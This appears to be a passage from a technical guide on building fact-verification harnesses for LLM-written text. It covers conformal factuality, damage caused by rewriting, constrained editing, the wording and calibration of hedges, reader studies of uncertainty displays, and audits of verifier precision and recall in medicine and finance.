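The system removed a birth date and a sentence about award nominations from a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy but kept most of the account of his career. In a biography of the high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera, no claim scored high enough, so the system replaced the text with an admission of uncertainty and advice to use a search engine.

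The guarantee covers the average over all questions, not each answer or subject. If users asked about history and medicine equally often, a system could meet an 80% target by getting 95% of its history answers fully right and only 65% of its medical ones. The small calibration set also made the results vary. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeated the test with different random halves of their 50 examples, the share of fully correct texts had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

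*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when new cases differ from the labelled ones. It sets thresholds using claims written by GPT-4 and applies them to answers from smaller open models. The share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones also reduced that share sharply.

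Adding the same proportion of plausible false claims to the labelled examples restored the target but left many more answers empty. An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success under the guarantee. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how many answers still contain at least one claim.

Builders who use this method need to label new examples whenever they change the drafting model, the extraction step or the kinds of questions users can ask. The method also only deletes claims, so it would remove a wrong date even if a sub-agent had already found the right one. A harness should therefore correct contradicted claims first, then apply the threshold to the remaining claims.

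### Damage to text that nobody asked to change

A rewriter that regenerates the whole text can damage sentences that were right. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five research agents to revise their own reports. In some requests they pointed out missing content, in others they asked for formatting changes, and in the rest they only asked the agent to reflect and revise. The research questions came from three existing test sets, in which experts had listed what a good report should cover. The team used a model to check each report against every listed item before and after the revision.

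The agents made more than 90% of the specific changes requested. But across the three kinds of request, each agent lost or weakened between 16% and 28% of the content its report had already covered. The agents lost or weakened the most content after requests to add missing material, an average of 31%, and 21% even after formatting requests. Two of the researchers checked 60 of the model's judgements and agreed with at least 95% of them.

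Revision made citations worse too. After Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research was asked to reflect and revise, 68% of its reports had no citations. Agents also undid their own earlier fixes. By the fourth version, only 66% of the changes Sonar had been asked to make were still in place.

Turning the request into a detailed edit plan lowered the share of content damaged by OpenAI's agent from 29.6% to 16.1%. Giving the revision to a separate model lowered it to 10.7%, but the share of cited claims supported by their sources still fell by about 30 percentage points. OpenAI's agent ran on o4-mini, an older model. In a test on only ten questions, the stronger o3 version still damaged 19.1% of the content when asked to add something.

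Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, found similar damage in other kinds of documents. They gave 19 models pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting a charity's accounts by category and then merging them again. After 20 edits, the three best models had corrupted an average of 25% of the content.

A harness makes fewer edits, so the results after the first pair are more relevant. The three best models still scored 94% to 97%, where 100% means a perfect restoration. But the damage was concentrated in a few bad failures, with 6.5% to 13.9% of these models' runs already having lost at least 10 percentage points. A builder who tries the rewriter on a handful of texts could easily miss these failures.

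Newer models probably do better. The score after 20 edits rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later. Laban and colleagues also found that reorganising a whole document was harder for models than making local changes, which is a good reason for a harness to ask only for local changes.

### Limiting and checking the edits

The simplest safeguard is to prevent the rewriter from changing anything except the sentence being corrected. The harness can send it that sentence, the sentences around it, the verdict and the evidence, and ask for a replacement. Code then swaps the replacement into the draft.

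Experiments on configuration files and code support this design. In *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026), models that rewrote a whole configuration file succeeded between 2.4% and 97.6% of the time, depending on the model. Models almost always failed when they wrote a list of line changes for a strict program to apply. Code that replaced a specified part of the file always succeeded, although this tested only how the change was applied, not whether it was the right change. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) found that scattered line changes often make code edits less accurate and proposes replacing whole blocks of code, which would most naturally correspond to whole sentences in prose.

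The harness has to enforce the limit on edits, because giving a model editing tools isn't enough. Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for running code and writing files, and all four did worse than without them, partly because they mostly wrote out the files themselves instead of editing them with code.

After the edit, code should compare the two versions and reject any change outside the selected sentences. It should also list the names, numbers, quotations and links the edit removed. Each removal needs a reason in the verdicts. If a replacement sentence corrects a date but drops a supported figure, the harness should request another replacement.

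The harness then has to extract and verify the claims in every changed sentence, because a correction can add a new error. *PatchWrite* (2026), which edits AI-written manuscripts, checks each small change mechanically and returns to the last good version if the check fails. A verification harness can't always restore the old sentence, since it may contain the original error. If a second correction also fails, the harness should delete the contradicted claim.

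Finally, a corrected fact may also appear elsewhere in the draft. If the mammography draft had a summary saying that AI "frees most of radiologists' reading time", correcting the workload figure in the body would leave the summary wrong. A search for the old number would miss it, because the summary says "most" instead of "two thirds". The extraction step should record which later sentences repeat or depend on each claim. After a correction, a model can check whether each of those sentences still follows, and the harness can edit and recheck any that don't.

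### The mammography draft, rewritten well and badly

The good version below follows the decision rule. The bad version comes from a rewriter that adds a hedge to everything.

| Draft | Good rewrite | Bad rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women found that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it. | A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women found that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of the cancers diagnosed at or between screenings, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it. | A Swedish trial of perhaps 106,000 women suggests that radiologists using AI may have detected roughly 80.5% of cancers, against possibly 73.8% for two radiologists without it. |
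| AI cut cancers between screenings by 12%. | Cancers between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant and may be due to chance. | AI may have cut cancers between screenings by around 12%. |
| It reduced reading workload by two thirds. | Interim results from the first 80,033 women showed a 44% cut in reading workload. | It might have reduced reading workload by two thirds. |
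| Women in the trial preferred it. | (deleted) | Women in the trial possibly preferred it. |

The good rewrite keeps the detection rates and adds which cancers they cover. It also keeps the 12%, which is correct, and removes only the claim that AI caused the difference. It corrects the number in the workload sentence and adds that the number comes from interim results. It cuts the sentence about the women's preference because the search found no evidence and nothing else depends on that sentence. If the user had asked what the women thought, the rewriter should instead have said that the search found no published answer.

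The bad rewrite hedges figures that match the trial's own paper. "May have cut" is accurate for cancers found between screenings, where the effect is uncertain, but readers can't tell that this hedge is justified because the rewrite hedges everything else too. The workload sentence is worse, because the evidence rules out a cut of two thirds and "might" leaves that false figure in the text.

A verifier could miss this mistake on a second check, because a statement that something might have happened is hard to contradict. So the harness should also check that each contradicted detail is gone from the new version. Here, a search for "two thirds" would catch the mistake.

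## Wording uncertainty so that readers understand it

"AI may have cut cancers between screenings" could mean that a search found nothing on the question, that trials disagree, that one trial gave an imprecise answer, or that AI probably did cut them. Only the imprecise answer fits the Swedish trial, and "may" doesn't tell the reader that. The reason for the doubt matters because it affects what the reader should do next:

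| Message | What the harness found | What a reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| The search found no evidence | Nothing relevant | Look elsewhere, or ask someone who would know |
| The sources disagree | Credible sources with incompatible answers | Compare them and find out why they differ |
| The source itself is unsure | A source that reports its own doubt, such as a wide confidence interval | Wait for better data |
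| The claim is probably true | A measured success rate for similar claims | Rely on it if a mistake would do little harm |

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) points out that fact-checking systems usually express uncertainty as a number or a hedge, without showing which evidence conflicts. Its method, CLUE, finds passages that agree or conflict and uses them to guide the model's explanation of its uncertainty. People rated these explanations more helpful than ones the model wrote without that guidance.

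Before telling readers that sources disagree, the verifier has to rule out two other situations. First, the sources may describe different years, regions or groups, in which case they can all be right. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) labels this separately as "complementary information". For example, whether a vaccine protects better than infection depends on the disease, so studies of two diseases can differ without disagreeing. Second, parts of a single sentence may get different verdicts, which *CoVer* (2026) distinguishes from a conflict between documents over one fact. In "AI cut cancers between screenings by 12%", the number is supported and the claim that AI caused the drop is unverified, but no two sources conflict over it.

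Sources express different degrees of doubt. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) sorts the phrases doctors use in clinical notes into five levels, from firm denial ("no evidence of pneumonia") through "probable", "possible" and "unclear" to phrases that assert nothing. For example, a doctor who writes "rule out pneumonia" means only that someone should check for it. A rewriter that turned all of the last four levels into "may have pneumonia" would lose distinctions that affect treatment.

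### Why "unverified" is not a probability

A rewriter may be tempted to translate "unverified" as "probably" or "probably not". Neither follows from the verdict. The earlier calculation for empty searches assumed that a search never finds support for a false claim, but some searches do. Suppose that 90% of a model's claims on some subject are true, and that a search comes back empty for 30% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 900 are true and 270 of those get an empty search. Of the 100 false claims, 90 do. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a claim is true after an empty search is

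P(true | empty) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.27 / 0.36 = 75%.

The empty search has lowered the probability from 90% to 75%, so the claim is less certain than before but still likely. Other starting points give very different answers:

| True before the search | Search empty if true | Search empty if false | True after an empty search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 90% | 75% |
| 50% | 30% | 90% | 25% |
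| 90% | 80% | 90% | 89% |
| 90% | 3% | 90% | 23% |

The verdict is "unverified" in all four rows. If these rates are unknown, the honest wording describes the search and gives no probability. To justify the word "probably", a builder has to collect unverified claims of the same kind and have people establish how many are true. A rate measured on dates in biographies is a poor guide to the rate for drug doses.

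### What calibration measures

Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the statements are true. Of all the claims a harness words as 80% likely, about 80% should turn out to be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups claims by confidence and averages the gap in each group:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *n*) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|,

where *n*ᵢ is the number of claims in group *i* and *n* is the total. Suppose readers take "very likely" to mean 90% and "possibly" to mean 40%. If a harness uses each phrase for 100 claims, and 70 of the first group and 50 of the second are true, the gaps are 20 and 10 percentage points and the ECE is 15.

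A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful hedges. If 70% of a model's claims are true and it labels every claim 70% likely, its ECE is zero, but readers can't tell which claims to doubt.

Measuring the calibration of words also requires knowing how readers interpret them. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), Tao, Yeh and colleagues had crowd workers rate how confident 10,000 hedged answers sounded, from 0 to 100, then trained a small model to predict the ratings. The model's typical error was about 7 points, half that of GPT-5 with a simple prompt. Readers probably disagree more than the remaining ratings suggest, because the team discarded about three quarters of the ratings as unreliable or too far from the average.

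The models in the study hedged poorly by default. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, GPT-5-mini had an expected calibration error of 0.48, which fell to 0.34 when it was prompted to hedge if unsure. Training models to state their confidence is a separate approach, but a harness can't use it on a model it doesn't control.

Models also have trouble putting a known probability into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of simulated forecasts, such as the chance of a flood next year. Each model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. The two differ because a forecast of 50% can come from plenty of data or hardly any.

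GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards using the phrases in a consistent order. Most other models scored much lower for likelihood, and all of them tended to describe certainty with middling phrases such as "somewhat certain". GPT-5.4 scored 0.57 when certainty was measured another way. Giving the models the exact figures instead of raw samples didn't help, so they seem to have trouble choosing the words. A harness can avoid this problem by having code look up the phrase in a table.

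### Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, built such a lookup. Their method, RALC, adjusts the confidence of an answer and then finds hedges that express the new level:

1. **Estimate the confidence.** RALC represents confidence as a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. When RALC starts from the wording of the answer, the mean, μ = α/(α + β), is the average confidence that readers take from it. The sum α + β, called the concentration, is higher when readers agree more closely.
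2. **Correct the mean.** Platt scaling, a form of logistic regression, uses answers already marked right or wrong to learn two numbers, *w* and *b*. The corrected mean is μ′ = σ(*w* × ln(μ/(1 − μ)) + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The concentration stays the same.
3. **Build a lexicon of hedges.** This happens in advance. A model inserts each hedge into a set of statements, three other models rate how confident the results sound, and RALC fits a Beta distribution to the ratings.
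4. **Find the nearest match.** RALC shortlists the 30 hedges whose means are closest to the corrected mean. It ranks them by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to shift one curve's probability to turn it into the other, and keeps the best five.
5. **Rewrite the answer.** A language model receives the answer and the five hedges and edits the wording to match.

Suppose a model writes "The bridge opened in 1932", and readers' impressions of its confidence follow a Beta distribution with α = 18 and β = 2, so the mean is 0.90 and the concentration is 20. Fitting Platt scaling to past answers, in which the model sounded too confident, gave *w* = 0.6 and *b* = −0.7. The log-odds of the mean are ln(0.90/0.10), or about 2.197, and 0.6 × 2.197 − 0.7 is about 0.618. The corrected mean is σ(0.618), or about 0.65. Keeping the concentration at 20 gives α = 13 and β = 7.

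Suppose the lexicon has "probably", with a mean of 0.66 and a concentration of 18, and "there's a fair chance that", with a mean of 0.65 and a concentration of 4. The second phrase's mean is closer to the target's, but readers disagree widely about what it implies, so its curve is much flatter than the target. "Probably" is the closer match overall, so the sentence becomes "The bridge probably opened in 1932".

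Yeh and colleagues tested RALC on five open models and three sets of short questions. They fitted the scaling on 30% of each set and tested on the rest. Besides ECE, they used their own measure, Faithfulness Divergence, which estimates how surprised a reader would be to learn whether the answer was right. It adds one to α if the answer was right or one to β if it was wrong, measures how much this changes the curve, and multiplies the result by the concentration. The measure therefore penalizes a wrong answer more if readers agreed that it sounded certain.

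RALC can also start from other estimates of confidence. The best one came from sampling 20 answers to each question and counting how many agreed:

| Question set | Fall in ECE | Fall in Faithfulness Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 50% | 22% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 59% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite misconceptions) | 45% | 66% |

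Yeh and colleagues also tried giving the rewriting model the target distribution without the lexicon. The confidence of the resulting text matched the target less closely, which is more evidence for choosing hedges by looking them up in the lexicon.

The gains may be smaller with human readers. The three models that rated the lexicon also judged the rewritten answers, so RALC may have learned wording that suits those models in particular, although the team compared the models' ratings with human ratings from Tao and colleagues. The tests also used short answers, each with one level of confidence. A long report contains many claims with different levels, and the experiment did not test how readers would cope with dozens of hedges or whether the rewriter would attach each one to the right claim.

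### Whether hedges help readers find the errors

If *w* is positive, Platt scaling keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so a model that was more confident in a wrong answer than in a right one still will be. Better wording can't fix this, and sampling doesn't always reveal it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) shows a mathematics question on which a model's sampled answers agree on a wrong result.

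In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects readers. They define error verifiability as how well an answer's explanation helps someone judge whether the answer is right. The rater's accuracy alone would be a misleading measure, because if a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer scores 90% without detecting a single error.

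Their balanced measure corrects for this. A rater first judges each answer without its explanation, which sorts the answers into four groups:

- right answers that the rater accepted
- right answers that the rater rejected
- wrong answers that the rater accepted
- wrong answers that the rater rejected

The team then measures how often a rater who sees the explanation judges correctly in each group, and averages the four rates with equal weight. A rater who accepts everything after seeing the explanations gets 100% in the first two groups and 0% in the last two, for a score of 0.5. Explanations that always led to the correct judgement would score 1.

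Zhu and colleagues tested hedging by ranking answers by the model's confidence and rewriting the least confident ones to sound unsure. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the words the model wrote, a score it gave itself, and the probability it assigned to its answer being true. They varied the share of answers they rewrote from 0% to 100%. In most cases, rewriting either none or all of the answers worked best, whereas an intermediate share would have worked best if the model's confidence had identified the errors. The improvement was usually below 0.02, and hedging every answer worked about as well as choosing which to hedge.

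Adding outside checks worked better. In a method called oracle-rephrase, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each atomic claim in an explanation as correct, incorrect or not verifiable, and a rewriter marked the flagged claims. Across three small open models, this raised the balanced score by 0.045 to 0.086 on MMLU and by 0.026 to 0.069 on TruthfulQA, from baselines of 0.63 to 0.69. Comparing an explanation with the model's alternative answers helped on mathematics but not consistently on factual questions, probably because readers can spot a contradiction in a calculation without outside facts.

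This doesn't contradict RALC's results, because RALC lowers the average gap between confidence and accuracy, while the balanced measure tests whether readers can tell right answers from wrong ones. Telling them apart matters more for a harness, and the study suggests basing hedges on the verifier's findings rather than the drafting model's confidence.

The evidence has large gaps. The raters in the main tests were three inexpensive language models. The human study had only 19 undergraduates, who judged answers to 40 competition mathematics problems, and the models' agreement with them was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The students did slightly worse with explanations than without (80.9% against 83.6%). No people judged the hedged answers or the answers with fact-checking notes. The fact-checker was a stronger model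 giving its own judgement, so the result doesn't show how readers would respond to notes based on searches.

### How people respond to hedges

People disagree about what confidence means. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users of AI chatbots. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. Some switched between meanings during the interview. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer. A harness should therefore label any number with what it measures.

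The same team showed 5,151 American adults a single chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some saw a label or percentage for the chatbot's confidence, some saw sources, and some saw neither. These indicators had small effects on people's opinions of the chatbot, and the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw. Participants gave opinions of only one answer, so the experiment can't show how hedges affect decisions or what people learn from using a harness for months.

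In a separate survey of 1,000 users, the most common ways of checking an answer included searching online and reading the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common. The interviewees also liked seeing the relevant excerpt from a source, which a harness already has from its research step. However, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can raise trust even when they support a claim only weakly. A harness shouldn't attach a loosely related page to an unverified claim, because the link may lead readers to trust the claim despite the hedge.

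More detail about uncertainty isn't always better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with help from an AI model that was wrong on four of them. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

People agreed with the AI more often when words were shaded to show uncertainty (73.0%) than when they saw no uncertainty information (67.4%). Scores for each step made them less likely to open links or search the web. None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% to 65.7%. The scores came from GPT-4o-mini, an old model, and were often too high for wrong answers, so the study is mainly a warning about displaying unreliable scores in a convincing format. Verdicts from research could do better,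 but readers may also check less because the harness seems to have already checked for them.

Small differences in phrasing can also change how much readers rely on an answer. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Sunnie Kim and others in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers. This is a good reason to leave supported claims unhedged.

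### How models drop the qualifications in their sources

When a model rewrites a cautious source, the result can sound certain. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports, rewrite the findings as news, and simplify the radiology sentences for patients. One report gave a lung disease as a possible explanation for what the scan showed, but a model's paraphrase stated it as the cause.

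Rewrites expressed a different level of certainty from the source in 12.5% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and task. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Larger models had the same problem: Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 55.7% of news rewrites and GPT-5.4 in 46.1%. A model made these judgements, and it matched the average human opinion better than individual people did. But the people agreed with each other only weakly, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

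Repeated rewriting can make claims sound increasingly certain. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, 20% sounded more certain after one round and 40% after five. This matters for a harness because evidence may pass through several models before reaching the reader, including a summariser, a verifier and a rewriter.

Du and colleagues found a similar pattern when three models summarised 1,200 clinical documents for doctors or rewrote them for patients. When a finding appeared in the new text, the models kept its original level of certainty only 34% to 46% of the time. In 38% to 45% of cases, they removed the qualifying phrase and stated the finding as definite. These figures cover more than hedges, because about a third of the annotated phrases were firm denials such as "no evidence of".

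Instructions help but don't solve the problem. Telling the models to preserve uncertain statements raised the share that kept their original level of certainty to between 43% and 63%. In Belem and colleagues' tests, adding three instructions, including one to preserve certainty, lowered the share of news rewrites with altered certainty from 64% to 42%. The remaining errors raised and lowered certainty about equally often, so the rewrites were no longer biased towards certainty.

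Checking afterwards looks more promising, because models recognise hedges better than they preserve them. When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched 78% of phrases to the correct one of Du and colleagues' five levels, though it was weakest on "possible", which is often the hedge that matters. A harness can give a separate model the source's exact words and the rewritten sentence, then ask it specific questions about them. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has a suitable checklist, which includes questions about whether a summary leaves out words such as "may" or presents a preliminary finding as established. The harness should use the passage that the sub-agent stored, because a summary of it may already have lost the qualifiers.

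### Wording for each message

The bridge and the town in these examples are invented.

| Message | Usable wording | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| The search found no evidence | "A search of the trial's publications found nothing on whether women preferred AI-supported screening." | "Women possibly preferred AI-supported screening." |
| The sources disagree | "The census put the town's population in 2021 at 41,000, but the tax office counted 36,000 that year." | "The town may have had about 41,000 people." |
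| The source itself is unsure | "Cancers between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the trial's margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more." | "AI may have cut cancers between screenings." |
| The claim is probably true | "The bridge probably opened in 1932. In tests, about 65% of similar statements were correct." | "The bridge may have opened in 1932." |

When a search finds nothing, the rewriter should delete the claim unless it has a reason to mention it. If it does mention the claim, it should say what the sub-agent searched, so that the reader knows where else to look. When sources disagree, the rewriter should name them and explain why they differ, if the sub-agent found out. When a source states something with uncertainty, the rewriter should keep the source's own qualifier or margin of error. It should write "probably" only if the harness has a measured rate for that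 kind of claim, and otherwise use one of the other three messages.

A claim can be uncertain for more than one reason. If a search finds only one trial of a treatment and that trial is small, the writer can say, "One small trial found a benefit, but with a wide margin of error, and a search found no other trials." Writing only that the treatment "may" help would hide both reasons from the reader.

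Code can store the wordings as templates and fill in names, dates and figures from the verifier's record. It should insert the completed wordings after the last model has edited the text, or check them against the record again before release, because a model editing for style can change "found nothing on whether women preferred" to "women did not prefer".

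## How often the harness itself is wrong

Most evaluations of verification harnesses count every flagged claim as wrong and every accepted claim as correct. Masimov and colleagues tested this assumption on their cardiology harness. They manually checked all 606 claims that its verifier flagged and found that fewer than half were wrong.

### The cardiology audit

The team wrote 160 questions about four European heart guidelines. One hundred described a patient, using details from published case reports, and the other 60 asked for facts such as treatment thresholds. GPT-5.4 answered from memory, so the drafts contained natural errors. GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, split each draft into claims and compared each claim with the five most similar guideline passages. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the contradicted claims and the harness checked the new text, repeating this for up to three rounds.

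The team ran each question three times, with a new draft each time, and the harness checked every draft with four search set-ups, producing 480 drafts and 1,920 final answers. The simplest set-up searched large chunks of the guidelines, and another split their tables into single recommendations. Of the other two, one also limited the search to the right guideline and the other to the right section of it. These limits relied on the team's record of where each question came from, which a harness won't have for most users' questions.

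The flagged claims fell into four groups:

| What the flagged claim turned out to be | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An error that contradicts the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| A correct claim, wrongly flagged | 235 | 39% |
| Correct according to another source, and not contradicted by the guideline | 50 | 8% |
| Based on a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

These numbers count a claim each time the verifier flagged it. Behind the 284 flags were 59 distinct errors, which the team used to measure error recall:

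| Search set-up | Flag precision | Error recall, one run | Error recall, three runs combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large chunks | 44.7% | 35.6% | 71% |
| Single recommendations | 46.8% | 37.9% | 71% |
| Single recommendations, right guideline | 45.2% | 37.9% | 73% |
| Single recommendations, right section | 50.6% | 41.2% | 80% |

Flag precision may be somewhat higher than 47%. A clinician reviewed the claims that the team had labelled as errors, but the paper describes no such review of the 235 labelled as correct. GPT-5.4, acting as a second judge, agreed with the verifier that 113 of those 235 contradicted the guideline. If all 113 were errors, flag precision would be 66%. That is a generous upper limit, because the judge read the same passages as the verifier and could have misread them in the same way. Counting the claims based on other guideline versions as errors would raise flag precision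 from 47% to 53%.

The recall figures are harder to interpret. The team knew about the 59 errors only because the verifier had flagged each of them at least once. Errors it never flagged are missing from the calculation, which makes recall look too high. Each run also used a new draft, which makes the one-run figures look too low, because an error can be counted as missed when the draft didn't contain it.

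Because each run used a new draft, combining three runs may also help less than it appears to in the table. A user receives only one draft, and catching an error in another doesn't improve the one they receive. To benefit, a harness would have to run the verifier three times on the same draft, which the team didn't test.

The second judge re-examined the 606 flags and 300 acceptances and agreed with the verifier on 74.2% of these 906 verdicts. Cohen's kappa was 0.505, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If the harness had acted only on flags that both models supported, it would have kept 234 of the 284 correct flags and 113 of the 235 false alarms. Flag precision would have risen from 47% to 61%.

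### What the 1.7% figure leaves out

Masimov and colleagues report that the harness reduced genuine errors to 1.7% of final answers (32 of 1,920). They based this figure on the 76 claims that the verifier still rejected in the final answers, 49 of which they found to be wrong. The figure therefore leaves out every wrong claim that the verifier accepted. The 49 are also the easiest errors to deal with, because a harness could delete any claim that it still rejects after the last correction.

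To estimate the missed errors, the clinician judged 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts. The claims came from the 300 acceptances that the second judge had re-examined. Of the 289 that the judge also accepted, the clinician reviewed 89 chosen at random and found 2 wrong. Of the 11 that the judge disputed, the clinician reviewed all and found 3 wrong. Weighting the two groups by size gives

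(289/300) × (2/89) + (11/300) × (3/11) = 3.2%.

If the same error rate holds across all 14,274 accepted claims, about 452 of them are wrong (95% confidence interval, 95 to 963). The errors were small changes to real recommendations. Two answers gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170, and another listed a Class IIa recommendation as the stronger Class I.

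Answers averaged about 7.4 accepted claims. If 3.2% of those claims were wrong and the errors were independent, about one answer in five would contain a wrong claim that the verifier had accepted. The confidence interval corresponds to a range of 5% to 40% of answers. These figures would be lower if errors clustered in the same answers, but the true share is probably still well above 1.7%.

The paper also reports that the harness reduced errors "by roughly an order of magnitude", from 284 to 32. But this compares 284 flagged claims with 32 answers. Counted in claims, the fall is from 284 to 49, a factor of 5.8. Adding the estimated 452 accepted errors to both counts makes it a fall from 736 to 501, or about a third. Given the interval for that estimate, the reduction could be anywhere from 19% to 62%. Even these figures may be too favourable, because the 49 don't include errors that the rewriter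 introduced and the verifier then accepted.

Correction had introduced 17 of the 49 remaining errors, or 35%. Another 26 were original errors that the harness had failed to fix. The damage often began when the verifier flagged a correct claim and the rewriter was told to fix it. Of 75 distinct correct claims flagged this way, 15 became errors and 17 became weaker statements. The second judge would not have flagged 20 of the 44 instances that the paper counts as correction harm, so a better verifier would have prevented some of the damage without any change to the rewriter.

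### Results from oncology and finance

A study of cancer questions found fewer false alarms but a similar problem with missed errors. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to draft answers from guideline passages, check each atomic claim against newly retrieved passages, and rewrite the claims it judged false. People then judged both the accepted and the flagged claims, so the recall figures account for errors the harness missed.

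| Question set | Answers | Error recall | Flag precision | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to choose the prompts | 50 | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 60 | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Real cases from a hospital's tumour board | 40 | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 65 | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

The harness improved about 41 of the 215 answers and made 9 worse. It was most useful on the tumour board cases, which were the hardest. Most of the other questions had direct answers in the guidelines, so many of those drafts needed no correction.

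The 78% recall comes from the questions the team used to choose its prompts. On the other sets, the harness caught only about half the errors. The perfect flag precision on the second set is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the harness flagged something in only about 7 of the 60 answers.

The "80% hallucination detection rate" in the abstract is for MedGemma 27B on the questions used to choose the prompts. With GPT-4o, the harness detected between 25% and 50% of hallucinations on the three cancer sets.

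As Vladika and colleagues added worked examples to their prompts, recall rose from 44% to 78%, but the share of flags that were correct fell from 95% to 61%. They chose the higher recall because they reasoned that the rewriting step could dismiss false alarms. But on the tumour board cases, rewriting made 17% of the wrongly flagged claims false.

They also compared their harness with Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer without looking anything up. On a benchmark of medical guideline adherence, Self-Refine raised GPT-4o's score by 2.9 points and the harness raised it by 1.1. For Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, the harness raised the score by 4.4 points and Self-Refine by 0.8. The benchmark is a poor test of a harness that is supposed to change only false claims, because it awards credit for meeting a list of criteria, and an answer may gain points by adding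 missing content as well as by correcting errors.

The highest flag precision from a large sample is 94%, in the finance paper *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, where reviewers agreed with 188 of 200 "refuted" verdicts. Before comparing a claim with a number from a company's filings, the program checked that both referred to the same company, period, unit and accounting definition. If any of these differed, it couldn't treat a difference between the numbers as a contradiction. In contrast, the cardiology verifier decided from one short prompt whether a passage applied to the claim. The finance result doesn't show how many errors the program missed, because the results for accepted claims are missing from the manuscript.

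In the finance study, only 1.2% to 1.8% of claims contradicted the filings, but 37% to 41% of memos contained at least one such claim. Errors sometimes clustered in the same memos. Memos written with OpenAI's Codex had about 63 claims each, and 1.77% of those claims contradicted the filings. If the errors had been independent, 68% of the memos would have contained at least one, but the program found errors in only 37%, with an average of three in each affected memo.

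### When checking adds more errors than it removes

A harness changes the number of errors in two ways: it repairs some false claims, and it damages some true ones. The result is

errors afterwards = *F* × (1 − *R* × *c*) + *T* × *a* × *h*,

where

- *F* and *T* are the numbers of false and true claims in the draft
- *R* is error recall
- *c* is the repair rate, the share of flagged false claims that the rewriter fixes
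- *a* is the false-alarm rate, the share of true claims that the verifier flags
- *h* is the harm rate, the share of those false alarms that the rewriter turns into errors.

The cardiology audit gives realistic values for the rewriter. It fixed 38 of the 59 distinct errors, so *c* is about 0.65, and damaged 15 of the 75 correct claims that the verifier had flagged, so *h* is 0.2. Suppose the verifier has an error recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. For a draft with 100 claims, 10 of them false, the formula gives

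10 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.65) + 90 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 4.8 + 1.8 = 6.6.

The same harness does worse as the drafts get better:

| False claims before | Left unrepaired | Added by rewriting | False claims afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

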